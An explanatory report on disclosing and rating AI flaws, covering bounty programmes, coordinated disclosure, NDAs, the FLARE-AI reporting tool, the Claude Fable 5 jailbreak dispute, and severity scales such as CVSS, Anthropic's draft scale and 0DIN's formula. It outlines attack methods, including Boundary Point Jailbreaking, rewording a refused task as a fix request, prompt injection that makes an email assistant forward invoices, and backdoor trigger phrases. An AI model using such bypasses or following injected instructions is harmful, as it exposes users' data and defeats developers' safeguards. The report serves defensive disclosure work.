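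Anthropic limits its security bounty to infrastructure and code, and asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address. It also runs two jailbreak programmes. One, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. The other accepts jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks.

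Microsoft grades AI flaws on a separate severity table. Piao and colleagues count it among the nine companies that most actively encourage AI reports. They found that it had revised its AI rules more often than any other company, mostly to adjust its criteria and prices. In the table below, the entries for Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the maker of Grok, rely on Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

| Developer | Injection that harms another user | Jailbreak | Terms for a jailbreak report |
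|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Accepted for its effect; up to $20,000 | Excluded; feedback tools in the product | Unpaid, with no promise of action |
| OpenAI | Accepted by the safety bounty if it works at least half the time | Excluded from the safety bounty; occasional private campaigns | Up to $25,000 in the 2026 biology campaign; confidential |
| Anthropic | Not named; the security bounty covers infrastructure and code | Excluded from the security bounty; separate biology and cyber programmes, and an email address | Biology: up to $35,000, confidential. Cyber: unpaid, and the finder may publish once the timing is agreed |
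| Microsoft | Graded on a severity table for AI flaws | No dedicated route that Barton-Cooper and Gleave identify | None identified |
| Meta | Focus on ordinary breaches, such as access to another user's account | Excluded | No programme |
| SpaceXAI | Focus on ordinary breaches, as at Meta | Excluded from the bounty; an email address for safety | Unpaid |

Reports of conventional security flaws still earn the most. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its maximum payment for an exceptional critical vulnerability to $172,000 including bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Mozilla's 0DIN, which buys findings about several companies' models, pays $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards.

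### Where to report a suspected backdoor

Suppose the company discovers that a phrase makes its email assistant leak files. Under Google's table, a backdoor qualifies if an attacker can reliably trigger it in a model that Google owns and operates, and if the model's output is used to change a victim's account or data. Much the same conditions apply to poisoned training data. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly flawed code might not qualify.

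Neither Anthropic's security bounty nor OpenAI's safety bounty lists backdoors. Anthropic's gives no reward for compromises that involve an insider, or for dependency hijacking, in which an attacker replaces a package that other software relies on with a malicious version. Both are plausible ways to get a backdoor into a model. OpenAI considers unlisted flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy, but a trigger phrase may have no such remedy until someone finds the poisoned documents.

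The best first recipient is probably the security team of the company that trained the model, whether or not it pays for reports. That team can find out who had access to the weights and search the training data for the trigger phrase. A useful report would give the trigger, the conditions under which it works, and the hash of the model file if the finder has one. If the company downloaded an open model, it should also tell the site that hosts the file, because somebody may have altered that copy after the developer released it.

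If the report goes only to the people who train the model's behaviour, they may treat the leak as bad conduct and train the model to stop. That kind of training did not reliably work in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. Even if it did work here, nobody would have looked for the person who planted the phrase or for other models trained on the same documents.

### When a finding falls between two teams

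OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams both sort reports and can pass them between the two programmes. Google's security engineers review abuse reports. Anthropic's biology programme tests the classifiers around its models and sends people who find ordinary software flaws elsewhere. Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* reports that OpenAI also has a separate framework for tracking misalignment incidents. If a model gets around a technical control, the case could therefore go to the security team, the safety team or the people who track misalignment, depending on who noticed it and whether an outsider was involved.

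Separate teams make sense because few people can judge both a permissions error and a set of answers about pathogens. But the division causes problems when one weakness has effects in more than one category. For example, the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues described worked both as a jailbreak and in injections, where it let strangers take over agents. Under Google's table, a report of only the jailbreak would have been out of scope, so the security team might not have heard of the weakness until somebody worked out the injection.

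Reports can also fail to reach the people who train the model. Microsoft's repairs after EchoLeak protect Copilot's users, but not the users of another company's assistant built on the same model. The people who train that model therefore need to know that it followed a stranger's instructions.

The process can work well when a report has a clear owner. Rai describes how researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used flaws in the software behind OpenAI's community forum to reach an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and a private code repository. They reported the flaws through the bug bounty, and OpenAI fixed them. Many AI failures have no such owner. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving the same kinds of company and found that most concerned unsafe content, which the bounties usually leave out.

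### What coordinated disclosure assumes

In software security, a finder normally reports a flaw to the vendor in private and waits for an agreed period before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. During that period, the vendor confirms the flaw, works out which versions contain it, and prepares a fix to protect its users. The deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software, publishes 90 days after it reports a bug, whether or not the vendor has fixed it.

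The simplest version of the procedure assumes that one vendor is responsible. EchoLeak involved two companies, since the product was Microsoft's and the model, by Aim Labs' account, was OpenAI's. A jailbreak can involve more, because the same attack may work on several companies' models. In FAR.AI's tests, many of the expert's attacks worked on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Software products also share flaws, usually because they contain the same component, and their vendors can check whether they use it. A model developer often can't tell whether a jailbreak works without trying it, so a useful warning has to include the jailbreak itself.

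The procedure also depends on a fix closing the flaw. After a programmer corrects a faulty line of code, the same input normally fails every time, but a model may refuse on one attempt and comply on the next. After 20 failures in a row, an attack's true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because an attack with that rate would fail all 20 attempts, if they were independent, about 5% of the time. Even a much longer test covers only the wordings the testers tried. Software patches can be incomplete as well, but an engineer can usually read the patch and see what it changes.

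An advisory normally lists the vulnerable versions of a product, which is difficult for a model that runs on the developer's servers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Claude, for example, has several versions and modes, and people can use it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name, and the developer may update the classifiers around a model without changing that name. With open models, by contrast, anyone who has downloaded a vulnerable copy can keep using it indefinitely.

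AI is changing disclosure for ordinary software too. In November 2026 Anthropic said it believes two assumptions behind disclosure norms are no longer true, that people make fixes at human speed and that someone else is unlikely to find the same flaw soon. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, vendors will have 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws that Claude finds in their software, starting with reports made in January 2027. Project Zero plans to reach 30 days a year later. These deadlines do not apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. But rediscovery seems to matter for jailbreaks as well, because secrecy gives less protection when an automated search can find a working attack for $58.

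Coordinated disclosure can still be useful for models. In August 2026, the non-profit evaluator Transluce adopted its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which treats universal jailbreaks and a few other severe safeguard failures as security vulnerabilities. Transluce reports these to the developer first and generally publishes within 60 days. It classes most other problems, such as flattery or manipulation, as behavioural flaws and decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. Publishing a behavioural flaw immediately may help people choose a safer product without helping an attacker.

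Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability requires a specific and feasible technical fix, so universal jailbreaks don't fit it neatly. But in practice its policy separates a jailbreak that gives access to weapons information from a rude answer. Google handles both through the same feedback tools.

### Why injections get CVE numbers and jailbreaks rarely do

CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gives each flaw a number so that people discussing or repairing it know they mean the same one. A companion catalogue, CWE, lists general types of weakness. Its entry CWE-1427 covers programs that put outside input into a language model's prompt in a way that leaves the model unable to tell that input from the developer's instructions.

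A prompt injection can get a CVE number when it lets an attacker violate the security of an identifiable product, for example by reading data or taking actions without authority. EchoLeak qualified, even though customers had nothing to install. Piao and colleagues describe an outcome-oriented view in which it doesn't matter whether a command that leaks data exploits a database or a language model. The weakness categories are less settled. The two EchoLeak records use the older classes "command injection" and "injection", so a search for CWE-1427 alone would miss them.

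Most jailbreaks do not fit the catalogue, because they don't give anyone new permissions or access to another person's data. The same trick may also work on several companies' models, and there may be no version that stops it. A prompt that lets a model break out of the isolated environment where it runs code would fit much more easily, because it defeats an ordinary security boundary. 0DIN calls this an interpreter jailbreak and pays $2,500 for it, several times what it pays for getting past a model's refusals.

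Without a catalogue entry, a company that deploys a model has no standard way to check whether somebody has reported a particular jailbreak or the developer has dealt with it. Giving every successful wording its own entry would hardly help, though. CVE was already receiving an average of 174 entries a day in early 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). An official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has called for AI companies to work more closely with the programme. That could help flaws in their products get numbered faster, but it would not by itself make a failed refusal count as a security vulnerability.

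### The terms for reporting a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. In their August 2026 critique, they write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave has contacts at most of the companies, but says the companies still dispute the severity of findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards. These experiences show that developers can fail to act on reports, but not how often they do.

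They also say that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak directly to a developer. That seems too strong for Anthropic, whose security policy of May 2026 gives an email address where anyone can report jailbreaks. But Anthropic asks only for enough detail to reproduce the problem and sets no terms for grading or publishing it. Barton-Cooper's experience with SpaceXAI also shows that a reporting address is of little use if nobody answers.

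Their strongest complaint is about confidentiality. Anyone who joins Anthropic's biology programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it. OpenAI's 2026 biology campaign puts all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA. An embargo in software security normally ends after a few months, but neither programme's published terms give an end date. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic itself may use, share and publish the submitted data indefinitely.

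Anthropic's security bounty has different terms. Researchers must wait for written confirmation before publishing a vulnerability, but Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish and will never try to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. Someone who finds a software flaw in an Anthropic product can therefore expect to discuss it publicly one day, while someone who finds a biology jailbreak may never be able to.

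The companies also judge the reports themselves. Anthropic pays according to an internal rubric and its own discretion, and OpenAI decides whether a partial success earns anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company that advertises how well its systems withstand outside testers has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Software vendors often rate their own bugs too, but others can check the rating once the flaw is public. Under an indefinite NDA, a participant who disagrees with the rating cannot show the evidence to anyone else.

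Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 has different terms from the biology programme. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. The programme pays nothing. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly got access to Fable 5 suspended over its cyber capabilities within days of launch.

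Pressure may well explain when Anthropic opened the cyber programme, but the terms may differ partly because cyber and biology carry different risks. Anthropic argues that responsible disclosure of software vulnerabilities usually helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. Defenders have no equivalent of a software patch against biological weapons. A developer could reasonably want stricter rules for biology without having a good reason to make them permanent.

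### The case for secrecy

A software advisory can often warn people about a flaw without including a working attack. A jailbreak prompt is itself the attack, and someone who finds it online can paste it into a chat window without understanding it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, a terrorist group, trains its members to jailbreak models. If a finder publishes a universal jailbreak for biological or chemical weapons before the developer has blocked it, the people the safeguard was meant to stop may be the most eager to try it.

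The best argument for keeping a resolved jailbreak confidential for a time is that the same method may still work on other companies' models. The developer may also have blocked the exact method but not its close variants, in which case a full description would show attackers where to look. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks gives the lowest discoverability score to a method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

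The model's answers need separate treatment. Accurate instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous after every developer has fixed the jailbreak that produced them. Anthropic's test questions are also sensitive because they show what it considers worth protecting. Developers also could not use them for a fair test once they were public. Keeping this material secret permanently is easy to defend. Transluce makes a similar exception for information that would do more harm than good, especially if the affected model is open and nobody can patch every copy.

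But researchers can keep an attack secret from the public and still tell other developers, who can't protect their users from an attack they don't know about. After a fix, researchers could also say publicly, without revealing the prompt, that a certain model had a universal jailbreak, what kind of harm it allowed, and how long the developer took to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA along these lines. It would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers tell governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period.

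Overly strict terms can make a leak more likely, because an NDA binds only the people who agree to it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers already publish on X instead of signing, and that people discussing OpenAI's biology campaign online objected to its NDA. Anthropic has acknowledged a related danger, that somebody might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid channel.

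### FLARE-AI and a shared clearinghouse

In 2024 researchers held a workshop on how outsiders should evaluate AI systems. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* reports that the participants called for standardised flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI, and better infrastructure for sharing findings. Shayne Longpre led the resulting 2025 paper on third-party flaw disclosure, which extended disclosure beyond security vulnerabilities to other flaws in AI systems.

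Longpre and colleagues then compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let reporters stay anonymous. One form had seven fields and another had 53, and someone who filled in one company's form would often have to start again for the next. The researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

Their remedy is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released in July 2026. They developed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A report goes through it roughly as follows:

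1. The reporter says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. For such images, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the material, because merely possessing it can be a crime.
2. The answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are compulsory, and a full report can have up to 30.
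3. The tool produces a standard report that other software can read. It keeps no copy on a central server.
4. The reporter downloads the report or chooses who should receive it, from a list that includes developers, incident databases and security agencies.

The employee with the malware jailbreak would only need to say that a malicious person could use it, not decide whether it is an alignment problem or a vulnerability. The company that found the trigger phrase could send one report to the model's developer, the site that hosts the model and an outside coordinator.

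One possible recipient is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated responses to software flaws since 1988. The university says the center's staff will review reports from FLARE-AI, look for the same weakness in other products, and contact the companies involved where warranted. They can also assign CVE numbers. This would help most with injections and backdoors in identifiable products. For a jailbreak, the main benefit would be alerting several developers at once.

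*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the July release of FLARE-AI as a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations. Separate portals still exist. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* directs anyone who wants CISA to act on a report to a new CISA platform, which became compulsory for such reports after 17 November 2026. FLARE-AI also can't make a developer read a report or stop the developer from disputing it.

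Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take on more of this work. It would receive jailbreaks throughout the year, check who was submitting them, and grade them by a standard all the developers helped write. It would then warn every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Once the embargo ended, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund supported by the developers, and release figures on how quickly each company fixed the problems.

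A clearinghouse of this kind would hold a collection of working attacks, which would attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues recognise the same risk in centralising reports about unpatched flaws, which is one reason FLARE-AI leaves the report with the person who wrote it. A body that grades jailbreaks can't avoid the risk as easily, because its experts need to see the prompts and some of the answers. It would need strict access controls and probably specialists for each kind of harm.

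Developers would also have to trust it with embarrassing information about their products. Some already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use that arrangement. In the meantime, they want each developer to take three steps that don't depend on its competitors: open a year-round channel, publish its grading rubric, and let an independent expert hear appeals.

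## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged?

A clearinghouse that graded jailbreaks would need a standard that both developers and governments accept. No such standard existed in June 2026, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a single jailbreak was and a widely used model went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Anthropic describes this model as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than every other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had applied to any model.

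Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the government issued an export control directive on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. The ban included Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government restored selected organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic of "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online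 after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the Washington think tank CNAS published while Fable 5 was still offline, quotes both the administration and Anthropic. The administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak. By CNAS's account, the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model. Anthropic described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had only "verbal evidence". If Anthropic had nothing more than that, it could not have fixed much at that point, though officials who believed the source had some reason not to wait.

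After reviewing the report with Amazon and the government, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of Mythos's distinctive abilities and involved only routine defensive work.

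Katie Moussouris, a security specialist known for her work on bug bounties, took an even milder view. By her account, quoted in Willison (2026), the Amazon researchers asked the models to look for security issues in open-source code with known flaws and in new code with planted flaws. After Fable 5 refused, they asked for the code to be fixed, then turned the output into scripts that test the patches, which took several steps and a good deal of manual work.

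So the parties didn't even agree that this was a jailbreak. Fable 5 had refused one wording of a task and accepted another, which is how many jailbreaks work, but asking for a fix isn't a trick. Anthropic lists fixing simple or already identified flaws among the benign uses it doesn't mean to block, and repairing code is a permitted objective in Siu and colleagues' terms. The scripts are harder to classify, because a script that checks a patch often has to attempt the attack the patch should stop.

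Anthropic says it sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this zone the safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classes Amazon's technique as minor.

Most of the evidence for that comes from Anthropic itself. Its comparison with weaker models is relevant, but if Moussouris is right that the test material contained known and planted flaws, it is not very surprising that weaker models could find them. It matters more whether the same wording would have led Fable 5 to flaws that no other public model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but its comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. In the quoted description,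 the administration vouches for the source but gives no technical detail.

Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique and says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, which Anthropic did not claim.

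The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no rate, but even a low rate can matter when attacks are rare. Suppose one coding request in 100,000 is an attack, and a classifier blocks 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. It would block about 1,000 harmless requests for every attack it stopped. Resilient Cyber's author triggered the classifiers while using Fable 5 to look for recent literature on jailbreaks, and the system passed the request to an older model.

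Techniques other than Amazon's also worked. Hall (2026) writes in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 0DIN, which buys jailbreaks, found 11 known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor. Both statements could be true, since the number of working jailbreaks doesn't measure how much harm each one would allow.

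### What CVSS measures

Software engineers have a common scale for such arguments. CVSS gives a vulnerability a score from 0 to 10. Version 3.1, which many organisations still use, starts from eight judgements about the flaw. Four concern the attack: whether it works over a network (AV), how complex it is (AC), what privileges the attacker needs (PR) and whether another person has to do something (UI). Three concern the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability (C, I and A). The last, scope, records whether the damage crosses from the vulnerable component into something else. When it does not, the formula is

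impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)],

score = impact + 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI,

rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If the impact is zero, so is the score.

The stranger's email that makes the assistant forward invoices fits this formula fairly well. The attack works over a network (0.85), is simple (0.77) and needs no privileges (0.85), and the loss of confidentiality is high (0.56). The score is 7.5 if nobody else has to act, or 6.5 if the employee's request for a summary counts as an action. Assessors might disagree about whether it does, but that question is relevant to the attack's severity.

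The malware jailbreak scores zero, however destructive the malware is, because the scored impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability are all 0. Counting the model's refusals as part of the system's integrity would raise the score, but the score would then depend on that choice and not on the malware.

CVSS fits models badly in other ways too. It rates attack complexity as either low or high, but a jailbreak's success rate varies with the request, the attacker's skill and the number of tries. Measuring such rates took hundreds of thousands of attempts in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. A CVSS score also normally applies to particular versions of a product, but a model on its developer's servers may have no patched version, only a classifier that now catches the technique more often.

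The formula also has no term for what an attacker could do by other means. This is sensible for most software. A hole in one bank's server is just as serious when other banks have holes too, since the attacker wants this bank's money. But malware written by one model is much the same as malware written by another. If five public models will write it on request, jailbreaking a sixth gives the attacker very little.

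Even for ordinary software, security teams have become wary of relying on CVSS. Resilient Cyber criticizes it for measuring severity without accounting for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. It also notes that CISA has replaced the federal repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision procedure that accounts for more of the circumstances. Other teams supplement CVSS with EPSS, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

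The same objection applies to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique may be a nuisance in a customer service chatbot but a serious incident in an agent that controls a company's production systems. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft takes a similar position and would judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the technique alone.

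### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July 2026, days after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

Capability gain, scored from 0 to 4, measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, such as scanners, public exploit kits and other models. A 4 means the model produces work at the level of a domain expert, or speeds up experts significantly, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if many of the outputs are wrong and only an expert could identify the correct ones, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. If the score is 0, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

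Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. Breadth matters partly because real attacks have several stages, and a broad jailbreak is more likely to help with all of them.

Ease of weaponisation is how little work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack. A jailbreak that succeeds on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low. Anthropic separates this from capability gain because the two involve different kinds of expertise. A jailbreak could give a hacker expert-level exploits but require great skill with language models, or it could be trivial to use but give the hacker no new abilities.

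Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores makes sense on a scale like this, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the quantities behind them:

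log(a × b) = log a + log b.

If one jailbreak works for twice as many tasks as another and reaches twice as many attackers, the potential harm is perhaps four times as great. Simply adding points for each factor would give a well-known, easy jailbreak a positive score even if it gave attackers nothing new. The rule that scoring stops when the gain is zero prevents this.

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for instance, when a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, when no fix is likely soon, or when the technique is more dangerous when combined with another. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a simple SQL injection of the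 kind found in tutorials is rated CJS-0.

According to Anthropic's account of its tests, weaker models matched everything in the report, so Amazon's bypass would presumably be CJS-0 too. Someone who thought the technique could achieve more than the report showed would give it a higher score on the first axis. The scale would have helped the two sides identify what they disagreed about in June, but they would still have needed the missing experiment.

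### The same behaviour at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library. The flaw let attackers run almost any code on an affected system. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* cites an estimate that a tenth of all digital assets were vulnerable.

If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 to find the Log4Shell flaw, and no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have rated as severe because the attacker would have gained something that nobody else had. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw in the same code today would rate only CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains no capability.

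Log4Shell has a CVSS score of 10, and good scanners don't lower it, because CVSS rates the vulnerability itself, while CJS rates how much a jailbroken model helps in finding it. A company that still runs the vulnerable software has an urgent problem even though CJS rates the jailbreak that found the vulnerability as trivial.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyber jailbreaks. Two of the framework's four components, gain and scope, measure severity, and the other two, both kinds of ease, measure likelihood. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings before then. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* gives the fullest description of the framework.

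| Component | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt it | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Experts must steer it throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs large spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

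The combined scores give a rating from low to critical, and capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Getting a model to help knock a website offline would usually score zero for gain, because black-market services already do this cheaply. The score could be higher if the model made a stronger attack than the attacker could buy. The Forum leaves findings that score zero to the platform's usual policies and to conventional security ratings, so the developer may still need to act on them.

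Tom's Hardware finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft and notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, though it has no confirmation that one led to the other. The two define the top score for capability gain differently. Anthropic defines it by the work of human experts, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without its safeguards. Taken literally, the Forum's definition could give a jailbreak of a weak model both a 0 and a 3, because the jailbreak might remove every safeguard and still give the attacker nothing better than a model anyone can download for free. If capability gain is a ceiling, the score should be 0.

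How easy a jailbreak is to discover depends on who is looking for it. The UK AI Security Institute's testers had inside information from OpenAI when they jailbroke GPT-5.6, so those jailbreaks would probably score near the bottom for ease of discovery. FAR.AI's random search found cheap jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 that would score much higher, although they were not public before the search.

It is less clear how to judge severity when the search method is public but its results are not. CNAS describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK institute developed in February 2026 for models whose inner workings the attacker can't see. If a model refuses every harmful prompt, the attacker can't tell which attempts came close. The method therefore distorts the prompts with random noise until some get through, and the attacker tries to increase the share that does. As the attack text gets stronger,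 the attacker reduces the noise step by step until the undistorted prompts work. A jailbreak found this way may be secret, but a capable attacker who has read about the method could look for an equivalent one.

### Who sets the baseline?

Both scales depend on a baseline of what attackers can already do. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* called the choice of baseline an open question, and attackers' capabilities have been changing quickly since. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. By September the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable model that can also build them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple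 techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but CAISI's separate assessment also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Each release of a capable model with poor safeguards lowers the severity ratings of jailbreaks in other models. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocked this kind of work would have given attackers a great deal in June, but by October it would have given them only whatever Fable 5 could do better than GLM-5.3. If response time depends on the rating, the developer could then take longer to fix the jailbreak without having made its own model any safer.

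This is defensible if the purpose is to decide what to fix first. Staff who block something that criminals can download for free have less time to fix jailbreaks that add to the danger. Anthropic makes the related argument that if many models can find a flaw, Fable 5 should be able to find it too, so that more defenders fix it.

But rating the extra harm from each jailbreak separately can miss the harm that jailbreaks do together. Suppose ten companies have equally capable models, and each can be jailbroken into writing the same ransomware. Each jailbreak scores zero when assessed alone, because an attacker who lost access to one model could use the other nine. The ransomware would be much harder to get if all ten companies fixed their models, but the scale gives none of them a reason to start. A shared framework could rate the jailbreaks as a group against a world without any of them, but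 neither scale seems to provide for this.

Severity also depends on what counts as available. An expert with public tools might need a week to do what a novice with a jailbroken model can do in ten minutes. The technique is available in a sense without the jailbreak, but not to the novice. As Mitchell describes Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak can still count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or money needed. This exception is reasonable, and it means an assessor has to compare these requirements as well as outcomes.

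### Scoring by how far a jailbreak spreads

0DIN had a scoring system of its own before the Fable 5 dispute. It presented the system in 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* as an equivalent of CVSS, and uses it to sort the hundreds of reports that its bounty receives each month. The formula, as set out in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, is

score = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.30 RT + 0.30 FD).

BV is the share of vendors affected, and BM is the share of models. RT is the share of forbidden subjects that someone can adapt the technique to, and FD is the average fidelity of the answers, roughly how fully they deliver the forbidden content. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, covers two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity, which gives a score of 6.95.

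A technique that worked on only one model would have BV = 0.2 and BM = 0.1, so it could score at most 6.65, even if that model were the most dangerous in the world. A technique that worked on every model and subject with 50% fidelity would score 8.5. 0DIN deliberately gives more weight to working across vendors than to breaking several models from the same vendor, which probably share their training and classifiers.

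Spread can therefore raise a jailbreak's score with 0DIN and lower it on the other two scales. Anthropic argued that the finding was unimportant by showing that other companies' models could produce the same exploit. If the exploit had required a jailbreak on all of those models, and the same one had worked, 0DIN would have rated the jailbreak as more serious. 0DIN's score suits a buyer who wants to know how general a weakness is and how many companies to warn. It is much less useful to a government deciding whether one model has become dangerous, because the formula does not measure what the models can do.

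### What the scales leave out

Anthropic's scale and the Forum's do not cover prompt injection and would be difficult to extend to it. A stranger who gets an email assistant to forward invoices gains the employee's access but no new capability, since anybody can forward an email. Capability gain would be zero and the scoring would stop, even if the stranger had stolen every invoice the company ever sent. CVSS handles this case but gives nothing for the malware, so a developer that wanted to rank both in one queue would need some way to convert between the scores.

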